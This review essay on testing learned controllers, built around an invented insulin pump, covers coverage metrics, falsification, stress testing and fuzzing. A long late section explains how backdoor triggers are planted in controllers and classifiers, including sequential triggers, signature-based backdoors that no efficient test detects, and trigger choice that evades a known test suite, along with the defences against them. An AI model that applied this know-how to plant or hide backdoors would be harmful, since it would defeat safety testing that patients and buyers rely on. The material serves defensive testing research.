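Reinforcement-learning researchers instead count the states of the physical system. Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collects the states that a controller visits during training runs, projects them onto a two-dimensional map that keeps similar states close together, and divides the map into a grid. Coverage is the share of cells with at least one visited state. In a task where a cart balances a pole, starting more runs from little-visited states raised coverage by 19.5% and the reward by 42.3% after 1,000 runs.

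That result shows better training but provides little evidence about testing. Kusari didn't count faults, and earlier versions of the controller visited many of the states. The map can also place a safe state next to an unsafe one.

Still, covering states makes sense in a closed loop. Past events can affect what happens next only through the present condition of the physical system and the controller's memory. If tests could cover every combination of the two, they wouldn't need to cover different input orders. In practice, the tester has to group values into bands again, and some of the state, such as the insulin still active in a patient's body, doesn't appear in the controller's inputs.

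### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Most of the evidence is against using neuron coverage as a testing target. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified two standard attack algorithms, which search for inputs that a network gets wrong, to also raise neuron coverage. Test suites with higher coverage generally detected fewer defects, had less natural inputs and produced outputs biased towards particular classes.

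Earlier work had reported that high-coverage test suites found many faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes this to the search for adversarial examples rather than to the coverage. Adversarial examples occur throughout the fine divisions that these criteria create, so a tool that searches for them will find many in any part of that space. The same explanation could apply to DeepXplore's results, because it searched for inputs on which several networks disagreed while it was raising coverage.

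Another way to test the idea is to compare coverage-driven tools with attacks that ignore coverage. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) did this with gradient-based attacks, which calculate how each input should change to make the network err. The attacks uncovered more defects than the coverage-driven tools, and retraining on their results made the networks more robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended the experiments and confirmed that the coverage-driven tools were less effective. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title.

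Defenders of internal measures have mostly responded by refining them. One alternative, surprise adequacy, scores each test by how much the network's activity differs from its activity on the training data. Another, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how the neurons in each layer vary together. Yuan and colleagues designed it in 2023 to meet eight requirements for a good criterion, and it performed well in their experiments.

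Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute NLC's reported success. Adding a test can lower NLC, and running the same tests in a different order can change it. Such a measure can't serve as a checklist, because a suite could lose credit for something it has already tested. They also question the standard that the original experiments used to decide which test suites were better, under which NLC had done well.

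A more modest defence of internal measures is that they can supplement others. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that testing gives more assurance when it combines measures that depend on the network's structure with measures that don't. They add that structural measures are burdensome when developers keep retraining the model. CIT4DNN, a tool by Dwyer, Soffa and their co-authors, measures coverage without using the tested network. It applies combinatorial coverage to the internal coordinates of a generative model, a network that produces new inputs resembling real ones. This gives the tester varied and rare inputs that should still look natural.

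Much of this research concerns networks that classify single images, so we can't conclude from it whether state or transition coverage finds more faults in controllers. But given its findings, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that a high coverage score inside the network makes a controller safer.

### Covering situations and hazards

Zheng and colleagues also regard neural coverage as weak evidence for the safety of a whole system. They propose describing the world as objects, relations and conditions, and measuring coverage of those. A test suite would have to exercise the relevant situations, the changes between them, known hazards and rule violations. It would also have to test close to the limits of safe operation, including switches to a degraded mode.

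For the invented pump, three conditions matter: whether insulin is still active in the body, whether the pump's record of it is wrong, and whether the sensor signal is missing. The record can be wrong in the dangerous way only if insulin is active, which leaves six possible situations. A suite that covers all six must include the one in which the pump fails, where insulin is active, the record is wrong and the signal is missing. It doesn't matter whether an infusion-set change, a power reset or something else erased the record, so one situation can represent many sequences of events.

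The tester still has to get the system into each situation, and in a closed loop she can't simply set it. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, deal with this problem in driving tests where a generative model produces the surrounding traffic. A tester might request a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with no pedestrian. *WM-Cov* therefore separates the situations she requested from those that actually occurred, and then counts only valid ones:

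valid coverage = requested situations with valid evidence / all requested situations

A run is valid evidence if it is plausible, doesn't duplicate an earlier run and doesn't result from a flaw in the simulator. In the main experiment, 304 of 360 requests produced everything the tester had asked for, and the other 56 produced only part of it. Counting requests alone would have overstated what the suite had tested.

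The method sorts each run by operating conditions, type of interaction, level of risk, behaviour and kind of failure. It measures coverage of each category and of selected pairs, such as type of interaction and level of risk. Testing can stop when recent runs add little coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the estimated failure probability is precise enough. The tester chooses the thresholds for stopping and the weight of each category, so two teams could report different coverage for the same runs.

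Situation coverage also depends on a good list of situations. If a pump tester had never thought of a false insulin record, her suite could reach 100% coverage without testing one. But she could add it to her list after reading Tandem's published warning about its pump resets, without studying the network's weights.

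## Do searches that learn from earlier tests find rare failures sooner?

A tester chooses a covering suite before running any of it, so a near miss in the third test has no effect on the fourth. A guided search uses near misses to choose later tests. If glucose almost falls too low in one run, the search changes that run slightly and checks whether glucose falls further. Some guided searches have needed thousands of times fewer runs than random testing to find a failure, while others have only matched random testing. When a search finds no failure, that is weak evidence that none exists.

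### Turning a requirement into a margin

Falsification is an optimiser's search for a trace that breaks a stated safety requirement. A plain pass or fail is not enough for this, because the optimiser needs a number that shows how close each run came to failing. For the requirement that the invented pump must never let glucose fall below 54 mg/dL, the number is

margin = (lowest glucose during the run) − 54

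and a negative margin means failure. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, calculate such margins from requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measurements change over time. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the run, since one bad moment breaks the requirement. "At some point within 30 minutes" takes the largest, since one good moment is enough. If two requirements must both hold, the smaller margin counts.

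Suppose a tester starts from the order that makes the pump fail (manual dose, set change, dropout) and lets an optimiser vary the dose size and dropout length. With made-up numbers, a dose of 2 units and a 20-minute dropout bring glucose down to 75, so the margin is 21. The optimiser then tries a 30-minute dropout. Glucose falls to 66, the margin shrinks to 12, and the search continues from the 30-minute dropout.

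The search next tries a dose of 1.5 units, and the margin grows to 16. A simple optimiser would reject this step. Simulated annealing, which Tuncali and colleagues use, sometimes accepts a worse result so that the search doesn't get stuck in the first dip it finds. It accepts a margin that is 4 worse with probability e^(−4/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. The probability is 61% when T is 8 and only 2% when T is 1. A few steps later, the search finds a failure: 2.5 units and a 35-minute dropout take glucose down to 52, for a margin of −2.

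A follow-up from the same team, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), describes a guided search that found a requirement violation after 58 simulations, or about two hours. In that scenario, a simulated car turned left while another ran a red light. The team used only guided search there, so the result doesn't show that it was faster than random testing.

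### Starting from a covering array

The pump search was easier because it started with the events already in the order needed for the failure. If the set change came before the dose, no change to the length of the dropout would reveal this failure. The order of events also can't be changed gradually, so the margin may show no sign of the failure until the search happens to make the right swap.

A covering suite can supply the starting points for the search. Tests 1 and 7 of the pump's eight-test suite contain the fatal order. If the manual dose is small, all eight tests might pass, but those two would probably have the smallest margins. The tester can then keep the order of events from those two tests and search over doses and timings.

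Tuncali and colleagues tried this approach on a simulated car that uses a neural network to detect objects in camera images. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and sixteen parameters set details such as the cars' colours, the pedestrian's speed and whether there is fog. The parameters allow about 31 billion combinations, but 47 tests cover all 2,562 pairs of values.

Collisions were easy to find because the car's controller was simple. The team therefore looked for glancing cases, in which the car barely hits or barely misses something, and gave each method 20 trials of 200 simulations. Random testing did worst. Running the array and then randomly varying the continuous parameters of its most promising tests came closer to the boundary between hit and miss. Running the array and then simulated annealing came closest on average.

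This supports the combination, but it doesn't show that the array itself helped. Both combined methods continued from their best early tests. The experiment didn't include a comparison with 47 random early tests, which might have provided equally good starting points.

The follow-up used a larger array of 195 tests, then allowed up to 300 more simulations for each requirement:

| Requirement | Failures among the 195 array tests | Further failures from the search |
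|---|---|---|
| The car never collides | 67 | 5 |
| The camera system detects a visible object in time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision soon after a detection error | 67 | 12 |

The array took about two hours and each search about three and a half, and the array found far more failures per hour. But the controller failed a third of its tests, so its failures weren't rare, and the searches deliberately started from tests that had passed. For the first requirement, the search started from seven passing tests and found five collisions. A tester who had stopped after the array would have counted those seven tests as good evidence that the controller met the requirement.

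### The most likely way to fail

A search that only minimises a margin may find failures that hardly ever happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the aim as maximising

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

over all runs that end in failure. Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn, and p(xₜ | sₜ) is its probability in the current state of the simulation.

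A second learning program chooses the disturbances. At every step, it receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. At the end of the run, it receives a bonus if the run failed and a penalty equal to the miss distance if it didn't. The miss distance serves the same purpose as the margin in falsification.

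In the earlier invented figures for the pump, one set change in ten comes soon after a manual dose, and a dropout follows one in fifty of those. The logarithms of 1/10 and 1/50 add up to about −6.2. A failure that also needed a second dropout, with another 1 in 50 chance, would score about −10.1. The search would therefore favour the simpler failure, which users would also meet more often.

Lee and colleagues developed the method to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had no access to the system's internal state, but the search could steer the simulation by choosing the seeds of its random number generator, and could replay any run by reusing its seeds.

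A search of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each encounter, found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Several of these failures depended on the order and timing of events. In one, the collision avoidance system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft.

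The starting positions came from a model of encounters that are likely to end badly, and the search then chose the pilots' movements to make those encounters worse. The 18% is therefore not a failure rate, and it is not a speed-up either.

A variant of adaptive stress testing runs an old and a new system side by side and looks for disturbances that make only the new one fail. A tester could use it to search directly for failures introduced by retraining a learned controller. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, researchers have since extended adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models.

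### Estimating a failure rate from unusual tests

Guided searches run unusual tests on purpose, so the share of their tests that fail says nothing about how often the controller will fail in use. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws tests from a distribution q that contains many dangerous cases and gives each result a weight to account for how common that test would be in the operational profile p:

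estimated failure rate = (W₁C₁ + W₂C₂ + … + WₙCₙ) / n, where Wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Cᵢ is 1 if test xᵢ fails and 0 if it passes. Suppose the pump's trigger occurs on one day in 1,500, and the tester includes it in half of her simulated days. Each simulated day with the trigger has a weight of (1/1,500) / (1/2), or 1/750. If 50 of 100 simulated days contain the trigger and only those 50 fail, the estimated failure rate is 50 × (1/750) / 100, or 1 in 1,500.

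The estimate is correct on average only if q gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. If the tester's simulated days never included a power reset after a dose, failures caused by such resets would be missing from the estimate. An error in the operational profile also carries over into the estimate, because every weight depends on p.

A covering suite can use the same correction if the tester randomly reassigns its letters before each round, as described earlier. Each test is then equally likely to be any of the 720 orders, so its weight is 720 times the probability of its order in use. Over many rounds, the weighted results give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate on days when all six events occur. A single round has only eight tests, which is far too few for a useful estimate.

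### Learning to predict failures

A tester who can predict which tests are dangerous can more easily find failures and estimate their rate. Learning to predict this from the finished controller is hard when it rarely fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 runs after being trained for 300,000 runs. Collecting enough falls to train a predictor would have taken longer than training the controller.

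They used earlier versions of the controller instead, since these fail more often and the training log already contains their failures. They trained a neural network on this log to estimate the probability of failure from any starting condition. To find a failure, the tester draws many starting conditions at random, runs the controller from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the controller fails.

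A search that estimates the failure rate can use the predictor f to set the sampling distribution q. The estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x), where p(x) is the probability of condition x under the profile. If two conditions are equally likely under the profile, one that always leads to failure should therefore be sampled ten times as often as one that leads to failure 1% of the time.

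The table compares the method with random testing on a simulated racing car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and on the humanoid. The numbers of runs needed to find a failure are medians over five controllers, and the times include training the predictor.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: runs to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Car: time to find a failure | 2.7 hours | 6 minutes | 27 times |
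| Car: runs to estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid: runs to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Humanoid: time to find a failure | 77 hours | 76 minutes | 61 times |
| Humanoid: runs to estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

An estimate counted as good enough if it was within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. Reaching that accuracy takes many more runs than finding one failure, because the tests must include all the important kinds of failure.

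These gains are large even after accounting for the training of the predictor, but they depend on the assumption that weaker versions of the controller fail in ways related to the final one. If training removed every old weakness and introduced a new one, the predictor would direct testing to the wrong cases. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. They also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, much as *DreamTest* does. This often found failures quickly, but for one humanoid controller none of the old conditions caused a failure, although others did.

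The experiments searched only over starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's pose. To use the method on the pump, the tester would have to treat the whole day's schedule of events as the starting condition.

### Fuzzing a learned controller

Fuzzing means making small random changes to earlier test inputs and keeping the promising results. In 2022, Pang and colleagues introduced MDPFuzz, a fuzzing tool for learned controllers that combines a search for failures with a measure of coverage. It works as follows:

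1. Run the controller from random starting states and store these states in a pool.
2. Give each state a sensitivity score, which is the change in the controller's total reward when the state changes slightly.
3. Pick a state from the pool, favouring those with high sensitivity, then change it slightly and run the controller again.
4. Record any failure. If the run passes, add the new state to the pool if the controller earned less reward than before, or if the run went through an unfamiliar series of states.
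5. Return to step 3.

The last part of step 4 is the coverage guidance. The tool estimates how familiar a run is from how often its states and pairs of consecutive states have appeared in earlier runs. Like the transition coverage described earlier, this estimate accounts for order only from one step to the next.

Pang and colleagues reported that coverage guidance helped find more failures. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original code. In one test system, for example, the pool stored the final state of each run instead of the starting state. They wrote a new version and compared it with random testing and with the same fuzzer without coverage guidance, using 5,000 tests per method on seven systems.

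The full fuzzer and a version without coverage guidance both found more failures than random testing on six of the seven systems. The version without guidance found at least as many failures as the full fuzzer on every system, including 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance controller and 33% more in the driving simulator CARLA. On every system except CARLA, the full fuzzer spent more time calculating coverage than running tests. Mazouni and colleagues tried twenty further settings of the coverage measure, and none justified using it.

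This is good evidence that feedback from earlier tests helps and that this kind of coverage guidance doesn't, but it is weaker evidence about very rare failures. The hardest system was a simulated moon lander that failed from about one starting state in 200, so 5,000 random tests would find about 25 failures. All three methods did equally well on the lander, even though its failures were clustered, which should have helped the fuzzers.

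### What goes wrong in a search

A search can return many copies of the same failure. Uesato and colleagues note that a tester who knew the true failure probabilities would find a failure fastest by running the single most dangerous starting condition repeatedly, but this wouldn't help find a second kind of failure. In CARLA and one other system, the plots by Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters of failures while random testing found a wider variety. A search that finds more failures may therefore find fewer distinct faults. For the pump, a tester could check which three-event orders all the failing runs have in common. Fifty failures that share the dose, the set change and the dropout probably have one cause.

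A search also stalls where the margin is flat. The network in the earlier example orders a dangerous dose whenever at least 12 of its last 15 glucose readings are high. If its doses are normal for any smaller number, the margin doesn't indicate that failure is getting closer as the count rises from 3 to 11, so the optimiser has no trend to follow and can do little better than random testing.

One solution is to reward progress towards the failure. Sankur, Jéron and colleagues (2024), in *Requirement-Based Testing*, do this for ordinary programs that repeatedly receive an input and give an output. They use reinforcement learning to choose the inputs, and treat testing as a game where the tester tries to reach a chosen goal. Their method uses the written requirements to work out how many steps remain to the goal. It also identifies where the tester can force progress and where progress depends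 on the program's response.

In the largest version of one planning problem, random inputs never reached the goal within the time limit in 100 trials. A standard search that rewarded progress reached it in three trials. With the game analysis added, the search reached the goal in all 100 trials, taking 15 seconds on average. The analysis didn't always help. In one test of a distributed algorithm, the search reached the goal in 25 trials with the analysis and 34 without it.

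For the pump, the steps could be an active dose, then a wrong insulin record, then a lost signal. The search would get credit for reaching each step, even while glucose stayed normal. But the tester can set these steps only if she already suspects the sequence is dangerous.

Third, the search may find failures that don't matter. *Requirements-driven Test Generation* warns that if the only rule is to avoid collisions, the search will make other cars swerve into a test car that cannot escape. The requirement about detection errors in the table above avoids this by counting only collisions that come soon after such an error. Adaptive stress testing reduces the problem by favouring likely disturbances, but some of the aircraft failures it found still required a pilot to fly opposite to the system's instruction before complying.

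Errors in the simulator cause a similar problem. If a glucose simulator exaggerated the effect of two doses given within a minute, an optimiser set to minimise glucose would favour inputs that trigger that error, while random testing might rarely trigger it. The tester should therefore repeat any failure in a different simulator or on real hardware before blaming the controller.

### What a coverage criterion can add

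Lee and colleagues say that when adaptive stress testing finds no failure in an encounter, it is uncertain whether none exists or the search missed one. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* notes that stress testing gives no guarantees because it may not cover every scenario. A coverage criterion can at least show which orders of inputs the tester has tried.

It can also spread the effort. If a tester runs a separate search of 200 simulations from each of the pump's eight covering tests, she uses 1,600 simulations in total, and every three-event order appears in at least one starting test. A single search of 1,600 simulations might use them all on variations of one order. The separate searches would be slower if that order were the dangerous one, but the tester doesn't know this in advance.

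For failures with a flat margin, a tester can make each of the 120 three-event orders a goal and reward the search for each step it completes. The pump's tester can run any order directly, so this is only worthwhile for systems in which some orders are hard to reach.

Coverage doesn't indicate which doses or timings the optimiser should try within an order, so a search that starts from a covered order may still miss the dangerous values. Because a learned controller can behave in many new ways that are all safe, rewarding unfamiliar behaviour doesn't necessarily lead to failures either, as the MDPFuzz replication showed.

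## Can testing find a trigger that someone planted?

The invented pump's failure arose by accident during training, and any test suite that covers every three-event order is certain to include the sequence that triggers it. A backdoor, by contrast, is a behaviour that someone plants in a model so that it appears only in response to a chosen trigger, and the attacker can pick a trigger that the tests will miss.

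The attacker might be the company that trains the network, a supplier of training data, or whoever uploaded a model that the pump's maker later downloads. An attacker who has seen the pump's ten-test suite can choose a trigger from the four-event orders it leaves out. The tester can counter this by randomly reassigning the suite's letters after the model arrives, as described earlier. But the attacker can then use a longer trigger, and each extra step adds far more work for the tester than for the attacker.

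### Triggers spread over several steps

*BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a small patch in one camera image, from sequential triggers, which extend over several steps. Researchers have planted both kinds in controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used four simulated two-player games in which the trigger was a series of actions by the opponent, so the attacker didn't have to tamper with the controller's inputs. The controllers used recurrent networks, whose memory allowed the bad behaviour to continue after the trigger had ended. The table shows how often the controllers won.

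| Game | Normal controller | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between four-legged robots | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Race between humanoids | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| Humanoid runner against blocker | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Humanoid sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

In the first three games, the backdoor made almost no difference without the trigger, so ordinary test games would not have revealed it. The drop in sumo is too large to be chance over 1,000 games, but a buyer would notice it only by comparing the controller with a clean one.

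Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, planted triggers in a simulated scheduler that assigns computing jobs to machines. Each trigger depended on how four to six successive readings differed, so no single reading looked suspicious. The altered scheduler achieved 97.8% of a normal scheduler's performance on average when the trigger was absent. The trigger lowered performance 97.5% of the time, and performance recovered after a set number of steps.

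Even these short triggers are hard to cover because they require fairly precise differences between readings. If a tester divided the range of each reading into 100 levels, covering every possible sequence of four would take about 100 million readings.

### What long triggers cost to cover

Suppose a controller can receive any of six inputs at each step, and its trigger is one particular run of ten consecutive inputs. There are 6¹⁰ possible runs, and a de Bruijn sequence, the shortest sequence that contains all of them, is about 60 million inputs long. At one input a second, testing it takes about 700 days. If the trigger is 20 inputs long, the same test takes about 116 million years.

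Random testing is no better. It needs about 60 million inputs on average to produce a given ten-step run, and about 278 million, or nearly nine years of testing, to have a 99% chance of producing it. In one day of testing, either method has about a 1 in 700 chance of including the trigger.

A simulator that handled a million inputs a second would cover all ten-step runs in a minute. Twenty steps would take 116 years, and thirty steps about 7 billion years.

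If a trigger still worked with other inputs between its steps, 60 inputs would be enough to cover every ten-step order. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would therefore choose a trigger that any extra input interrupts.

The attacker would also avoid simple patterns. In the two-player games, the main trigger was the opponent standing still, which a tester could find by holding each possible action for a while. With six actions held for 100 steps each, this takes only 600 steps. The published experiments show that multi-step triggers work, but not that every long trigger is hard to find.

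### When a guided search finds the trigger

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for planted triggers without looking inside the controller. It builds a tree of possible opponent actions and spends more time on branches where the controller performs badly. It then replays the most damaging sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure. Each search could use up to 1,000 simulated episodes.

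In a race between humanoids, the guided search found a trigger in 99.7% of attempts, compared with 3.0% for random actions. In a race between four-legged robots, the figures were 94.6% and 58.6%. The hardest case was a simulated mobile network in which the triggers rarely activated the backdoor, where the guided search succeeded in 73.5% of attempts and random actions in 1.5%. The search found no triggers in clean controllers.

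This is strong evidence that a tester should search for planted triggers as well as cover short orders. But the search depends on feedback, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare triggers. If the first nine steps of a ten-step trigger don't affect performance, the search stalls, as it would with a flat margin.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can remove this feedback completely. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key.

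The attacker adds a signature check to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The check treats part of every input as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check, so the classifier gives its normal answer. With a secret key, the attacker can put a valid signature into an input and make the classifier give whatever answer the attacker wants. For example, if a bank buys a model for approving loans, the attacker can hide the signature in the last digits of the requested amount.

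Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, except with negligible probability, because finding one would mean forging a signature. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the key, which rules out trying every possible signature. Covering suites of fixed strength, random tests and guided searches are all efficient in this sense, so they have only a negligible chance of finding such an input.

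The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

This result applies to any classifier, but only when the tester judges the model by its outputs. Someone who examined the network's weights might notice the signature check, which the construction is not designed to hide. The result is also about single inputs, but a controller with memory could in principle receive a signature in pieces over many steps if the attacker controlled enough of those inputs. Controlling commands or settings would be easier than controlling glucose readings, which depend on the user's body.

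A second construction hides the trigger even from a tester who can see all the weights and the training data. The attacker trains the network exactly as agreed and tampers only with the random numbers that set some of its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of one-hidden-layer network, under stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the training that deep networks normally go through after their weights are first set at random.

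### Removing or reconstructing a backdoor

A tester who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the outputs. If the attacker can make only small changes to the input, enough noise will mask their effect. The tester has to know roughly how large those changes could be, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

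*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) removes backdoors by asking the model about other inputs. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function f with f(0) = 0. The defender picks a random input r and uses

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The model never receives x itself. If r is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs, so is x + r, and the model therefore receives two inputs that each look random and are very unlikely to contain the trigger. Related methods work when the correct answers are close to a polynomial or to one other family of functions. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and the ideal behaviour of a learned controller may not be close to either kind of function.

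A more recent reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), considers attackers who can only supply training examples, and whose secret rule for recognising triggers affects training only through the labels on those examples. If training can install the rule this way, the training procedure is a method for learning the rule. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to reconstruct the rule.

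Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker could install it and the defender could reconstruct it, but both failed when the rule was cryptographically hard.

This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker controls the random numbers or adds the signature check directly. It also doesn't help a tester find the first trigger, because the defender needs model access and a set of labelled examples that includes triggers. Kaneko notes that such examples often come from investigations after an incident.

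### An unplanted weakness in Go programs

A model can have a weakness that nobody planted and that ordinary use almost never reveals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found one in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent only to beat KataGo, starting against weaker versions of the program. This took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

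The opponent lost to human amateurs but won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was playing well above the level of the best humans. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting this weakness.

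In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which this attack was under way. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against an updated version that used little search. But after further training, the opponent won 47% of its games against the same version when that version used more search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table includes KataGo's search per move because more search generally makes the program harder to beat.

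| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repairs | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, before repairs | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more of this training | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on newer attacks too | 65,536 | 56% |
| Separate version, after nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |

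The attack on the December 2023 version exploited a new weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. The attacks on the last two versions again used rings, though with different shapes. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, and ring attacks beat that too. They tested no version later than May 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Training the programs against known attacks usually protected them from those attacks, so the repaired programs would have done well on a test suite made from past failures. Small variations of the same strategy still beat them. A tester could have listed "large ring of stones" as a situation to cover, but apparently nobody thought of it before the learned opponent found it.

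### What helps where coverage cannot

Buyers can reduce the risk of a planted trigger by controlling where the model and its training data come from. They need to check the data as well as the training company, because *BAFFLE* (2022) shows that an attacker can hide backdoors in a shared dataset. Even with clean data, a company could use Goldwasser and colleagues' second attack, which tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A buyer could supply those numbers herself and require a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training. Such proofs take much more computing than the training itself, and they work only if the buyer can specify the whole procedure, so they don't help a buyer who relies on the company to design it.

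Inspecting the network's internals can expose or remove some backdoors. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with the video game Pong, a small patch in the image cut a backdoored controller's average score from 1.0 to 0.03. BIRD, a method that removes neurons linked to the backdoor, raised the score to 0.96, but another method, Neural Cleanse, left it at −0.04. These results concern triggers in single images, which are simpler than sequences.

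Further training on normal games is less reliable. When Wang, Javed and colleagues tried it, the controllers' win rates after a trigger rose by 7 to 15 percentage points in three games and fell by 5 in the fourth. Training for longer made almost no further difference.

The maker can also limit which inputs reach the controller. If only authorised devices can send commands, an outsider has fewer ways to deliver a trigger. Rounding a setting removes the last digits, which could carry a hidden signal, although an attacker who expects this could use larger changes.

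A shorter memory can make complete coverage possible again. If a network receives only its last five inputs, each with six possible values, it has 7,776 possible histories. At one a second, a tester could check the network's action for every history in a little over two hours. She would also need to check how those actions add up in the physical system. A pump with so short a history might be worse at recognising unannounced meals. If testing misses a trigger, independent limits on the controller's actions can reduce the harm.

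## What does a passed test suite show about failures it did not find?

If a new version of the invented pump passes every test, the tester might conclude either that it will rarely fail in use, which is a statistical claim, or that it can't fail within some defined range of situations, which is a logical claim. These claims need different kinds of tests, and an order-covering suite alone doesn't fully support either.

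### From a clean record to a failure rate

Suppose each test fails with an unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a controller passes all n independent tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 3/n. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

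If the pump runs without failure for 300 test days drawn from the operational profile, the upper bound on its failure rate is one failure in 100 days. The original pump, which fails on one day in 1,500, would have an 82% chance of passing this test. The bound would be correct, but with 800,000 users it would allow 8,000 failures a day.

Testing cannot practically demonstrate much lower failure rates. The target most often quoted for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend it as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Demonstrating this target by testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility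 of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A pump that takes a reading every five minutes might qualify. If a simulator handled each reading in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take 380 years by their formula, or less than five months with a thousand simulators in parallel. Revisiting their own argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but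 add that the main doubt then concerns the test equipment and the oracle. For example, if the pump's simulator didn't clear the insulin record at a set change, the failure would not occur even in a billion simulated hours.

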